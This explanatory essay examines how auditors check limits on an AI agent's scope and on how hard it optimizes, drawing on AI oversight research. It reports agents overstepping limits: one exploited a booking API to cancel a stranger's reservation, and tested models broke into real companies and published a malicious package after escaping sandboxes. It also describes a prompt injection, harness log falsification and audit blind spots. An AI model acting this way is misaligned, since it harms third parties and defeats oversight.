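# Checking limits on what an AI system may do and on how hard it may optimize

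## The two kinds of limit and what an outsider can check

People who build, buy or regulate an artificial intelligence (AI) system can restrict it in two ways. A scope limit restricts which tasks the system may take on or which actions it may perform. For example, a customer-service program may be allowed to look up orders but not issue refunds. An intensity limit restricts how hard the system may optimize in any task, meaning how long and how far it may search for a better result. An outside auditor is anyone who checks such a limit without having built or run the system, such as a regulator, a hired assessor, a customer or another state. They depend on evidence that somebody else usually holds.

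Both limits matter most for agents. NDTV's *AI Assistant Hacks Gym Booking System* describes an AI agent as a chatbot with tools that reach the internet, email and credit cards, which can plan and carry out tasks of many steps. The language model inside an agent produces only text, so it acts by writing a tool call, a structured request such as "cancel reservation 4417", which ordinary software carries out. Someone can permit, refuse or record the action at each tool call.

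### A gym booking in Australia

In August 2026 the Australian broadcaster ABC News reported a case in which an agent pursued a small task much too hard. A man identified only as Andrew wanted a place in a popular morning class at his gym, so he asked OpenClaw, a free agent program he ran on Anthropic's language model Claude, to get him one. The agent found a flaw in the gym's booking software. *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (Axios, 2026) reports that it used the flaw to book him into classes months beyond the system's normal limit.

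Andrew was also fourth on the waiting list for a class later that week, and he asked whether the agent could move him to the top. The agent cancelled the reservation of the person in first place. In its message to Andrew, it wrote, "The API has zero authorisations checks on cancelling other people's reservations." An API (application programming interface) is the channel through which one program sends requests to another. The security writer Bruce Schneier quotes this line in *AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026), where he uses the case to illustrate a danger he had previously presented as hypothetical. Andrew told the agent to undo the cancellation, but it could not. He then had it write to the software supplier about the flaw, as The Indian Express' *OpenClaw AI agent asked to book gym class ends up hacking system* recounts.

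The story rests on one man's account to one broadcaster. Some of Schneier's readers doubted it because Andrew works for a company that sells AI products. The supplier told ABC that it did not discuss specific security matters. Retellings also differ. In the agent's own message, Andrew moves from fourth place to third, but in IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation*, he takes the first place. The Australian Signals Directorate, the government agency for cyber security, issued a notice about the case on 11 August, but ASD (2026) relied on the ABC report and published no findings of its own. Still, the mechanism is ordinary, since many web services check that a user has logged in but not whose record the user is changing.

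The ASD notice lists "over-optimisation" and "poorly enforced boundaries" as separate sources of risk, which is close to the distinction between intensity and scope. Andrew's task was narrow, but an agent confined to booking gym classes would have stayed within that limit while cancelling the stranger's reservation. A finer scope limit that let the agent create and cancel only Andrew's own reservations would have forbidden the cancellation. So would a crude intensity limit that required the agent to submit the ordinary form once and report back if the class was full.

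The two limits vary separately. An agent that fills in the form once and gives up has a narrow scope and a low intensity. The gym agent had a narrow scope and a high intensity, a combination that can also do good. In the same week, Axios reported that Claude had made a major advance on a 167-year-old mathematical problem after 650 failed ideas, with little more than encouragement from the supervising human. An office assistant that answers mail, reserves rooms and drafts memos, making one attempt at each and asking when it gets stuck, has a broad scope and a low intensity. An agent would have a broad scope and a high intensity if it had access to a company's bank account, email and code, and the owner told it to raise profits and left it running for a month.

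### Where the two ideas come from

K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave bounded AI work its fullest early treatment in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that very capable AI could consist of many services, each delivering "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times", rather than a single agent with open-ended goals. The bound on results is roughly a scope limit, and the bounds on resources and time are intensity limits.

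Drexler did not regard hard optimization as dangerous in itself. He argued that stronger optimization produces a more confined system, because abilities that do not serve the system's task take resources to build and run. If designers optimize the system for the task and penalize that use of resources, they will remove the surplus abilities, much as the builders of a racing car leave out the passenger seats. Drexler stated that this requires an objective bounded in space, time and scope, and scoring that penalizes both resource use and unintended effects on people.

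As far as anyone has reported, the gym agent met neither half of the second condition, because nothing penalized it for effort or for harm to other members. Drexler also wrote mainly about optimization during design, which narrows the product. But OpenClaw ran on a general-purpose model that could already probe an API, and the agent searched for a better booking while in use. Drexler expected that an efficient translation system would never plan a vehicle's path, which fits specialised software well but today's general models poorly.

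Drexler also sketched a form of auditing in which an observer watches which services a system uses, without needing to understand its internal workings. A system that organizes food production would be expected to use services for preparing and delivering food. He suggested that if it started to use services for synthesising neurotoxins, that might trigger a warning.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, started from the single powerful system that Drexler thought unnecessary. His *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (2016), on the online reference site Arbital, collects research problems for an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that carries out short-term goals set by its users and makes no long-term plans of its own. The rest depends on the definition of a task in Arbital's *Task (AI goal)*. A task is a goal that a system can achieve completely within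 a set period, with a finite amount of effort, while changing only a confined region of the world.

The last clause is the hard one, and the page shows why with the enchanted broomstick from Disney's version of "The Sorcerer's Apprentice". Suppose the broomstick must fill a cauldron before 1 pm. Its utility *U*, the score it tries to raise, is 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full and 0 otherwise. The expected utility of a policy π is then just the probability of success:

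E[*U* | π] = P(cauldron at least 90% full | π)

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In current AI systems, it is usually a trained model. A broomstick told to fill a cauldron can never be certain that the cauldron is full, because its camera or memory might be faulty. Each extra bucket slightly raises the probability that the cauldron is full, so a broomstick whose policy maximizes expected utility keeps pouring and floods the workshop, even though its goal concerned only one cauldron and one morning.

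A natural fix is to let the broomstick accept any policy for which E[*U* | π] ≥ 0.95. It may then stop once the cauldron is very probably full, but it doesn't have to, because the rule sets no limit on effort and flooding the workshop also meets the 0.95 threshold.

Arbital's *Mild optimization* names the missing property. A mildly optimizing system told to paint one car pink paints one car and stops. Nobody has a satisfactory general definition. One difficulty is that a system could do very little work itself but build a second system that optimizes without restraint, so the page proposes counting the second system's efforts against the first. Another proposal, the quantilizer, picks at random from the better part of a range of acceptable actions instead of always choosing the best one.

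Limits of either kind also have drawbacks. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* lists as an advantage that such a system can question its user before and during a task. A commenter on the page replied that a system needing human involvement in every medium- or long-term decision would soon become impractical, and would be at a great disadvantage to one that predicted the human's answer. If that is right, operators will be tempted to loosen their limits without telling anyone, and their customers and regulators will have reason to check. Engineers can seldom avoid this problem by removing a dangerous ability altogether. Yudkowsky pointed out in *Limited AGI* that ability in a particular domain often comes from a more general architecture, so there is no separate part to remove.

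### What auditors measure instead

Auditors cannot measure scope or intensity directly. A scope limit covers everything a system might do in any situation, but a log records only what it did in the situations that arose. Intensity is how many options the system considered in its search and how far from the ordinary it was prepared to go. The result may not show this, since two identical gym bookings could come from one attempt and from ten thousand. Auditors therefore measure stand-ins, which normally change with the limit but can stop doing so.

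The most common stand-in for scope is the tool permission, which lets an agent call a given program or service, sometimes only with certain inputs. A permission is misleading when the service can do more than the person granting it believes. IBTimes UK reported that the gym's website showed members how far ahead they could book, but the underlying system did not enforce that limit. An auditor reading Andrew's settings might have found a permission to use the gym's booking service and seen nothing wrong.

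An action whitelist is stricter because the software refuses any action that isn't on the list. But such a list usually names types of action and leaves out their consequences. For example, it could reasonably include "cancel reservation" without specifying whose reservation the system may cancel. An agent allowed to send email could also ask a person to take an action that isn't on the list.

Auditors can also check the sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to stop a program from affecting anything outside it. A sandbox fails when its builders have missed a way out. According to Axios, agents that OpenAI was testing in 2026 got out of their sandbox and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

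The usual stand-in for intensity is compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or multiplication. Some laws impose duties once a model's training exceeds a set number of FLOP. For a model in use, it is more convenient to count tokens, the units of text, often pieces of words, that a language model reads and writes. Providers also bill customers by the token.

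Compute is only a rough measure of how hard a system is optimizing. The gym agent went from the first request to the cancelled reservation in a few steps, the first of which took minutes. A compute meter on Andrew's account would probably have shown nothing unusual. A company whose model answers a million easy questions a day would use far more compute without any intense search.

The other stand-in for intensity is distance from a reference policy, which the parties accept as a safe enough baseline. The auditor compares the probabilities that the system's policy and the reference policy give to the same actions, usually with a measure called KL divergence, and treats a large gap as a sign of heavy optimization. Because the measure is an average, it could be small even for a policy that departs from the baseline in the rare situation where a stranger's reservation is in the way.

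How well the stand-ins for scope work also depends on intensity. Arbital's page on mild optimization observes that strong optimization puts stress on whatever flaws a system has, and a badly drawn permission is such a flaw. An agent that tries the form once will almost never discover that the server accepts other people's cancellations. An agent that keeps looking for another way may well discover it, so a permission list that is adequate for the first agent can be worthless for the second.

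### Auditing, enforcement and levels of access

Auditing means finding out whether someone kept a limit, and enforcement means stopping or punishing a breach. In the gym case, auditing was trivially easy for Andrew because the agent reported what it had done, but enforcement failed at every point. The server accepted the request, and the agent could not reverse it. The law offered little help either. IBTimes UK identified three offences in Australia's Commonwealth Criminal Code that cover such conduct, with maximum sentences of up to ten years, but each requires proof that a person knew the access or the change was unauthorised, and Andrew had only asked for a place in a class. The outlet found no report of charges, nor any sign that anyone had told the member who lost the reservation.

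Enforcement can also work without an audit. A server that checks the owner of every reservation would have blocked the cancellation without anyone monitoring it. ASD recommended measures of this type, namely proper authentication on online services and a human who reviews and approves an agent's actions. The power to audit and the power to enforce also often belong to different organizations. A hired assessor may see a company's records but have no authority to fine it, and a regulator who could fine the company may not have the records.

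How much an auditor can find out depends on access. At the lowest level, an auditor sees only public behaviour, which anyone can observe by using the product. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three depths of access to the model itself. With black-box access, evaluators send queries and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens. White-box access opens the whole model, so evaluators can inspect its internal activations and retrain it. The paper treats the time evaluators get separately from the information they get. Time is often short, and Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

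Inspecting a model, even its weights (the numbers that training sets), can show what it is able to do but not what it did last month. To learn what it did, an auditor needs company records or, better, an independent record, meaning a log of actions or resource use written by something the system does not control. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) treats the whole company as the subject of the audit and proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs), which differ in how much the auditor takes on trust.

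| Level | What the auditor works from | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks of tests, often through an API, and the company's own statements | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Undisclosed systems; any intentional concealment |
| AAL-2 | Months of direct evidence from records and sampled systems | Negligence; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Undisclosed training runs; long-running concealment |
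| AAL-3 | Full access and years of continuous monitoring | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs, if the compute accounts are good enough | Tampered monitoring or hardware; collusion between several parties |
| AAL-4 | Tamper-evident logs, checks on the hardware itself, short-notice inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Evasion techniques that nobody has yet thought of |

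In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues placed the best existing practice at AAL-1 and recommended AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They judged that AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible, but thought AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year if serious investment began soon. They roughly estimated that an AAL-1 engagement costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 engagement $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year.

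On this scale, scope limits are easier to check than intensity limits. An auditor at AAL-2 can compare a sample of permissions with a sample of logs. Compute accounting, or tracking how a company used its computing power, is technically difficult, and Brundage and colleagues expect auditors at the lower levels to take claims about it on trust. An auditor who wants to check intensity today therefore has to rely on the company's word or use measurements from a third party, such as a data-centre operator or a cloud provider.

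Four questions help to clarify any limit, whether it applies to an office agent or a driverless car: what it restricts, who writes the record, what a breach would look like in that record, and what even the full record would not show. In the gym case, the restrictions were a booking window and, presumably, a rule that members manage only their own places. The published record consists of the agent's messages to Andrew, and the supplier may hold server logs that it has not released. A breach would appear in those logs as a cancellation sent from one member's account against another member's reservation. The logs would not show how many other ways of moving up the waiting list the agent had considered first.

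## An office agent's permissions, checked against the records

A firm that gives an AI agent access to its email usually tells clients what the agent may not do. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes what an auditor would need in order to check one such assurance. In its example, a firm's agent reads a folder of documents on one matter, summarises them and emails documents to people, and the firm states that "a person approves every external email". Zhao and colleagues invented the firm and its records for teaching and ran no agent, so the example shows how a check would work, but not how many real firms would pass it.

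On 6 March 2026 the agent emailed an attachment to an outside press address after a user confirmed the message in the chat window. Whether that email broke the firm's promise depends on what counts as approval, which the firm's statement doesn't define. The statement also includes no dates or references to records.

### Rewriting the claim

Zhao and colleagues call a claim auditable if it specifies four things before anyone examines the evidence: the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The auditor must be able to obtain each record and know who writes it. "Our agent is safe" fails because it specifies none of the four. They adapted this test from an international standard for professionals who check an organization's statements on matters other than its past finances. Before accepting a job under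 that standard, a practitioner asks whether suitable criteria exist and whether the necessary evidence can be obtained.

The firm's rewritten claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent to an external address from 1 to 31 March 2026 met version 3 of policy P-7. The policy requires a grant to cover each of these emails. A grant is a permission issued by an authorization server, a separate program that decides what the agent may do. The grant must name the recipient and include the attachment's hash, a short string computed from the file that changes if the file is altered. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the email is sent. Grants that the agent obtains on its own behalf don't count.

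Three records are relevant to the claim, each written by a different system. The agent logs its own actions. The authorization server logs permission grants, and the firm's identity team exports that log. The mail gateway, which every external email must pass through, logs deliveries and computes each attachment's hash itself, and the IT department exports that log.

The decision rule allows three verdicts. The auditor finds the claim contradicted if the records show that even one covered email broke the policy, and supported only if there is evidence that the records captured every covered email and that each one complied. Otherwise the claim is undecidable, and the auditor must identify the missing record.

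The new claim is weaker than the original statement. It leaves out emails without attachments, and it lets a person approve a batch of documents for one recipient in a single step. A client who read the original statement probably expected something stricter. A firm could misuse the method by drafting a claim so narrow that it is almost sure to be supported, although a careful client could see what the firm had left out.

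### The evidence, email by email

The auditor first looks at the agent's configuration file, which lists its tools. The file turns on an approval step and grants an email tool with no limit on the recipient's domain. The missing limit is a weakness in the agent's scope, because the agent can write to anyone although its task involves only one outside lawyer. The auditor cannot decide the March claim from this file, which would look the same whether the agent had sent no emails or a thousand, and whether or not some of them had bypassed the approval step. To check what the agent did in March, the auditor needs a record of its runs.

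All three records agree on the email labelled tx-19, which met the policy. At 10:02:11 on 4 March, the authorization server logged that a user, Alvarez, had approved a grant for a particular recipient and attachment. Three seconds later, the agent logged that it was sending the email under that grant. One second after that, the gateway logged the delivery to the same recipient with a matching hash.

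The gateway logged the delivery of the email to the press address, tx-23. The agent's log contains a confirmation under Alvarez's account but no grant, and the authorization server's log, which is complete for the relevant period, contains no grant that covers the email. These records therefore contradict the March claim.

The confirmation isn't enough to support the claim, because the agent's own interface wrote it and it shows only that the interface registered a confirmation under someone's account. Zhao and colleagues cite a draft Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) standard on agent identity, under which such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization". Alvarez may well have read the email and wanted to send it, but the verdict concerns the policy, and no record in the case could establish what Alvarez understood.

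For a third email, tx-31, the agent's log contains neither a grant nor the identifier that links entries about one email across logs. The firm lost the authorization server's log for that hour when it moved its storage. Alvarez may have approved a grant and the evidence was lost with that log, or nobody may have approved anything. The verdict is therefore undecidable, and Zhao and colleagues stress that reporting a violation would be an error. The auditor reports the lost log separately, as a record-keeping failure.

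The last piece of evidence is an email missing from the agent's log. The log's signature is valid and its hash chain is intact. Each entry includes the hash of the previous one, so a later edit to an entry would break the chain. However, the gateway shows four external emails with attachments from the agent's account, and the log has entries for only three. The agent may have sent the fourth by an unlogged route, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the account. The verdict on this email is also undecidable until another record shows who sent it.

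### Why one breach refutes the claim and a clean log doesn't support it

The press email alone disproves the March claim, because the claim covers every email. To support the claim, an auditor has to rule out breaches among emails that may have left no trace. Zhao and colleagues use a simple model to prove how much harder this is. In the model, the audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, may leave actions out of its log but never invents any. Independent writers, such as the gateway, accurately record whatever passes through them, and the audited party can't change their records. A decision rule is sound if it never supports a false claim or contradicts a true one.

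Suppose the agent sent emails *a* and *b*, both with valid grants. In one possible world, it sent nothing else. In another, it also sent email *c* without a grant and left it out of the log. The log is identical in both worlds, so a rule that uses only the log must give the same verdict in both. The only sound verdict is "undecidable", because "supported" would be wrong if the agent sent *c* and "contradicted" would be wrong if it didn't. The paper derives three conditions for support from this argument.

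**Coverage by an independent record.** If the agent could commit a breach without changing any independent record, the auditor can never rule out email *c*. The gateway's log rules it out only if every external email has to pass through the gateway. The auditor should compare the two logs in both directions, since a delivery with no entry in the agent's log shows that the agent left an email out, and an entry with no delivery suggests that the recorded email never went out.

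The independent record must tie the authorization to the tool call's arguments, which are the values that determine its effect, such as the recipient and the attachment. If the record shows that Alvarez approved "send email" but omits the recipient, it is consistent with Alvarez having approved either this recipient or someone else. The same problem arises if only the agent recorded the approval. The IETF draft's minimum list of audit fields includes the requested action but not these arguments, so a log could satisfy the list and still fail this condition.

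A log has integrity if nobody has altered its entries, and it is complete if every relevant event has an entry. Signatures and hash chains protect only integrity, so the firm's log passed both checks even though the agent had never logged one email. Giving an outsider a copy of the chain's latest hash would expose later rewriting, but not an event the agent left out from the start.

These conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and the method relies heavily on the assumption that the gateway is accurate and beyond the audited party's control. Zhao and colleagues have not tested their method. They suggest doing so by planting known violations in a complete set of records, deleting some of the records, and measuring how often auditors reach the right verdict.

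*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides experimental evidence on the difference between integrity and completeness. It studies the harness, the software that carries out a model's tool calls and records what happened. In all sixteen agent frameworks the researchers examined, only the harness wrote the record. Three kept a log that the software could only add to, and the other thirteen kept nothing that an outsider could check. The researchers then added a hash chain to one harness and made that harness falsify its record as it ran. The hash chain verified in every run, including the 14 in which the harness left out a reply from the model and the other 14 in which it inserted a sentence the model had never produced.

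Records can also lose content when nobody tampers with them. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding tasks, rejects any reply that contains several tool calls and records neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, its records lacked tool calls in 19 of 28 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Such gaps were much rarer elsewhere. Among 365 unaltered records from all the harnesses, Dai and colleagues found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent.

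Careful reading of the records helped only a little. When the researchers altered one item in each of 115 records, Claude Sonnet 5 detected 49% of the alterations and wrongly flagged 5% of the originals. Gemini 3.1 Pro detected 85% but wrongly flagged 42% of the originals. A majority vote of human readers detected 37% and wrongly flagged 10%. Comparing two logs worked far better. The test environment kept its own log of the traffic between harness and model, and checking it against the harness's record exposed 64 of 66 alterations, with no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The researchers made these alterations themselves, so someone trying to evade the comparison might succeed more often. Still, the result strongly favours keeping a second, separately written log over strengthening the tamper protection on the first.

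### How permission systems enforce scope

An audit might find the press email weeks after it went out, but the gateway would have stopped it if it had checked for a grant before delivery. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, argues that a checkpoint outside the model should decide whether to allow each tool call.

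Written instructions alone are a weak way to protect data. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) tested five model configurations in 120 sessions, varying the strictness of a written privacy policy and how strongly an apparent authority pressed for the data. In half of the sessions, the model copied protected data into the arguments of a tool call. The rate ranged from 20.8% for the best configuration to 75% for the worst. Clearer policies reduced disclosure but didn't reliably prevent it. The final answer may not mention the leak, so a supervisor who reads only final answers could miss it.

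To limit how an agent uses the tools on its whitelist, the checkpoint must also inspect the arguments of each call. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of such systems, describes Progent, which tests each proposed call against rules about the tool and its arguments. For the office agent, such a rule could allow the email tool to send messages only to the outside lawyer.

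Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents*, add a check on what the agent says it is about to do. The agent must declare the tool, destination and size of the action, and the server compares the declaration with the call itself and with what the user authorized. For a numerical limit, the rule is:

amount in the call ≤ amount declared ≤ amount authorized

Suppose a user authorizes an export of up to 100 records and the agent declares 50. A call for 80 fails, even though it is within the user's limit, because it doesn't match the declaration. The server refuses contradictions and sends uncertain cases to a person. A persuasive explanation can never give the agent extra authority. In 136 test scenarios, the system always reached the specified decision and let through none of the 96 calls with serious contradictions. Since the system's authors also wrote the scenarios,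 this mainly shows that the software follows its own rules.

**Checks on sequences.** An agent may have good reason to read a confidential file and good reason to send an email, but emailing the file's contents to a stranger is a breach. To catch this, the checkpoint needs a history of earlier calls. Of the systems in Zhou and Zhang's survey, SEAgent looks for forbidden patterns in a graph of the agent's past interactions, and VIGIL checks the order of calls and traces where their values came from.

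Surapani and colleagues give the example of an assistant that a user asks to summarise the week's meetings. One invitation contains a line asking for the user's salary information to be sent to an outside address. This is a prompt injection, text planted in ordinary data that a model may treat as an instruction. A checkpoint with access to the task and the origin of the request blocks both the salary lookup and the email. A checkpoint at the mail service receives only a valid credential and an external recipient, so it must either allow this email or block all external ones. But it can stop a call that bypasses the agent's main program, so Surapani and colleagues recommend checks in both places.

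An agent often hands part of a task to a sub-agent that needs fewer permissions. A sub-agent that summarises documents, for example, needs to read one folder but doesn't need the email tool. Some systems therefore use credentials that let any holder add restrictions but nobody remove them, so permissions can only narrow with each handover.

*Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) compared full and narrowed credentials in a simulated environment with 8,100 possible actions. When the main agent passed on its full credential, an attacker who had taken over a sub-agent could reach all 8,100. With narrowed credentials, the attacker could reach an average of 1.5 across 2,000 random scenarios. Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells software for controlling agents. The low figure follows almost by definition, since the narrowed credential covered only the sub-agent's task.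 The high figure is more informative because it shows how much an organization exposes by passing credentials on unchanged.

Each check took about 2.6 microseconds, so simple checks add almost no delay. Surapani and colleagues say that judging whether a call serves the user's purpose could take much longer, tens to hundreds of milliseconds per call, which adds up in a task with hundreds of calls.

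Narrow permissions can still add up to more than the user allowed. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who authorizes an agent to buy one item. The agent delegates the job to two purchasing agents, each with permission to buy one, and they buy two. To prevent this, the system has to keep a shared count and reserve the item for one agent before either orders it.

A user or administrator can revoke a permission while the agent is working. This prevents future calls, but it can't recall a delivered email and may not stop a request the agent has already submitted. If a purchase request times out and the user then revokes the permission, the agent can't try again, but the first request may still have succeeded, and only the shop's record can show whether it did.

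### What most deployments cannot do

Developers often have to add these controls themselves. Dantuluri and Sundi found no built-in authorization in the default settings of three popular agent frameworks, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen. They also examined the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Its authorization rules tie each credential to a particular server and support short expiry times, but do not narrow permissions when one agent delegates to another. They ran their attacks only on LangGraph and assessed the others by inspecting the code or reading the specification.

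Even a carefully built system may be unable to limit what an agent reveals when it combines permitted tools. Suppose the office agent is allowed to tell clients which days a partner is away and to share the addresses of the firm's upcoming meetings. Neither fact is confidential, but a client who gets both could work out that the partner is visiting a company that is about to be sold. Each call would pass a check on its arguments, and each log entry would look compliant. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, calls this type of disclosure "composition".

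Surapani and colleagues compared ten families of security mechanisms with seven requirements for agent authorization. They found that none of the ten limited the combined use of information to what the task required. Tracking where data came from helps a little, but it shows only which sources contributed to an answer, not what a reader could infer from it. They rated only the literature they had reviewed, so an unpublished system might do better.

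Their review ends with a checklist of eight questions for organizations about to deploy an agent. The authors judge that most deployments lack a satisfactory answer to two of them. One is whether any permission depends on the model being truthful about its own intentions. The other is whether any two permitted tools could together disclose more than the task requires, and whether anything limits that combination. The authors base this on the literature and did not survey deployments. They cite a 2026 industry survey in which only 28% of organizations could trace their agents' actions to a responsible person across all their systems, but warn that such surveys may be biased.

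A restriction can also disappear on its way from the policy to the software that enforces it. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice, and the written policy records this correctly. The system then issues a credential that simply permits sending mail. The mail service finds the credential valid and would also accept a different document addressed to Bob. The authors express the requirement that this system violates as:

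α(*E*(*M*(*P*))) ⊆ ⟦*P*⟧

*P* is the approved policy, *M*(*P*) is the set of credentials and rules that implement it, and *E*(*M*(*P*)) is everything those controls let the agent do. The function α translates these effects into the policy's terms, and ⟦*P*⟧ is the set of effects that the policy permits. The controls must not allow anything that the policy forbids. To check this, an auditor has to compare the policy with what the credentials allow, because reading the policy or confirming that the credentials are genuine isn't enough.

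### How one general tool makes a short whitelist broad

The gap between a permission's name and its effects is largest for general-purpose tools. The office agent's whitelist might contain only three entries: read the matter folder, send email through the gateway, and run commands on the computer. The command line can start any program that the agent's account may use, so the third entry could allow the agent to copy other folders, delete files and send data to outside servers. Surapani and colleagues point out that an agent that can install software can also do whatever the new software can do, so the office agent's possible actions could grow while its whitelist stayed the same.

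A browser is nearly as broad, since it gives access to webmail, file-sharing sites, online shops and gym booking systems. It could also undermine the March audit, because the agent could send an attachment from a webmail account, bypassing the firm's mail gateway, and the gateway's log would no longer cover every external email. One extra permission can therefore leave auditors unable to settle a claim they could previously test, even if the agent never sends email this way. As in the gym case, the risk grows the harder the agent searches.

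Engineers can narrow a general tool by controlling the lower-level operations it triggers. ceLLMate, another system in Zhou and Zhang's survey, intercepts the requests a browser sends to websites and links them to recognisable actions such as making a purchase. A sandbox can restrict the files and network addresses a command reaches, but it can't check whether an email serves the user's purpose. Zhou and Zhang also propose that each tool come with a description of every effect it can have, including what data it sends and to whom. Someone would have to keep these descriptions up to date, because a tool can start forwarding data to another company without any change to its name or arguments.

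### How independent the auditor's evidence is

Even an auditor who has all the right logs must consider who could have changed them. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes grading every audit of an AI agent from 0 to 3 on three scales. The principal grade (*P*) depends on who appoints, pays and controls the auditor. The substrate grade (*S*) depends on how far the auditor's own AI tools share a model, software or hosting with the agent under audit. The evidence grade (*E*) depends on who could have altered the records without detection. The paper uses the lowest of the three as the overall grade, because someone seeking an undeserved pass needs to defeat only the weakest part of the audit.

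| Evidence grade | What the auditor relies on | What could still go undetected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent's own account | Changes by the agent or anyone above it |
| 1 | Logs controlled by the provider or operator | Rewriting by the operator, the host or the provider |
| 2 | Signed logs with a fingerprint held by an outside witness | False entries that the provider creates before the witness receives the fingerprint |
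| 3 | Records from protected hardware that proves which code ran | An attack on the protected hardware itself |

Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale is stricter than the model used by Zhao and colleagues, who treat the mail gateway and the authorization server as independent because other teams run them. But those teams belong to the same firm, and nobody outside it holds a fingerprint of any of the logs. The March evidence would therefore probably score a 1. That may be enough for a manager who wants to check on the agent. A client who suspects the firm would need an outside witness, as would a regulator examining an AI laboratory's logs of its own models.

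The substrate grade matters when auditors use AI themselves. Ghanem and Al-Bander consider an internal audit team that uses a second agent to recheck an invoice-processing agent's work. Both agents run on the same family of models, so a hidden instruction in a supplier's note that fools the invoice agent would probably fool the auditing agent too. The evidence consists of the provider's logs. This audit scores 1 for principal, 0 for substrate and 1 for evidence, so its overall grade is 0 despite the extra team and agent.

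In the paper's mathematical model, the second agent's check leads the team to report only 5.9% of the missed faults in the two classes that leave a trace in ordinary logs. It catches none in the other two classes, log tampering and secret coordination between the agents. These figures are calculated from assumed values, not measured. Varying the two main assumptions changed the 5.9% to between 2.0% and 15.7%.

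The overall grade can also rank audits in the wrong order. In the same model, an internal team with a very different set of AI tools and hardware-backed records gets an overall grade of 1, but it reports at least 51.6% of the missed faults in every class. An outside firm with a 2 on all three scales reports only 45.8% in its worst class. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want auditors to publish all three grades as well as the lowest one.

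A high evidence grade also doesn't show how much a record covers. If a program stops reading a file halfway through, it can still produce a signed and witnessed record of the half it read. Ghanem and Al-Bander require every important record to include a statement of whether the observation finished, which events or items it was meant to include, and what it left out and why. Without this statement, an auditor may draw conclusions only about what the record demonstrably covers. For the March claim, the gateway's log would need a statement that it includes every external email from 1 to 31 March and a list of any hours when the gateway wasn't recording.

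## Test environments that were meant to be sealed, 2026

A sandbox is a scope limit built into a program's surroundings, so it should hold whatever the program tries. AI developers depend on sandboxes most when they test how well a model can break into computers. To measure the model's full ability, they switch off the filters that stop customers from using it for hacking. In July and August 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that models under test had acted against real people or organizations on the internet.

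Most of these tests were capture-the-flag exercises. The model receives a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine to find secret data, the flag. Before the run, testers can check whether the sandbox is closed by trying to reach an outside address from inside it. During the run, they can watch the network traffic or the model's actions. Afterwards, they can read the transcript, which contains the model's written reasoning, its tool calls and the results.

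| Case | First known activity | Detected by the tester | Made public | Who noticed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, three incidents | April 2026 | 23–24 July | 30 July | Anthropic, in a search of old transcripts |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January 2026 | August | September | Anthropic, while collecting transcripts for outside investigators |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 8 July, after related activity from May | 19–20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | Hugging Face |
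| AISI | 25 July | 28 July | 4 August | AISI's security team |

### A connection nobody knew was open

Anthropic began reviewing its evaluation runs on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. Six ended in unauthorised access to real systems. These six runs made up three incidents, each affecting a different organisation.

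The test environments came from Irregular, a company that builds them for AI developers. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the machines were connected to the internet, and neither company knew.

In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target and found a real company with the same name online. It broke in, took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, it eventually wrote in its reasoning that the company was real, but it carried on. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company, whose credentials the model then used. In the sixth run, an internal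 research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It then concluded that the target was real and stopped.

None of the affected organizations had reported the intrusions before Anthropic contacted them on 27 July, and the two it managed to reach hadn't detected them. PyPI's automatic defences had removed the package, but Anthropic still had to tell PyPI's staff about the incident behind it.

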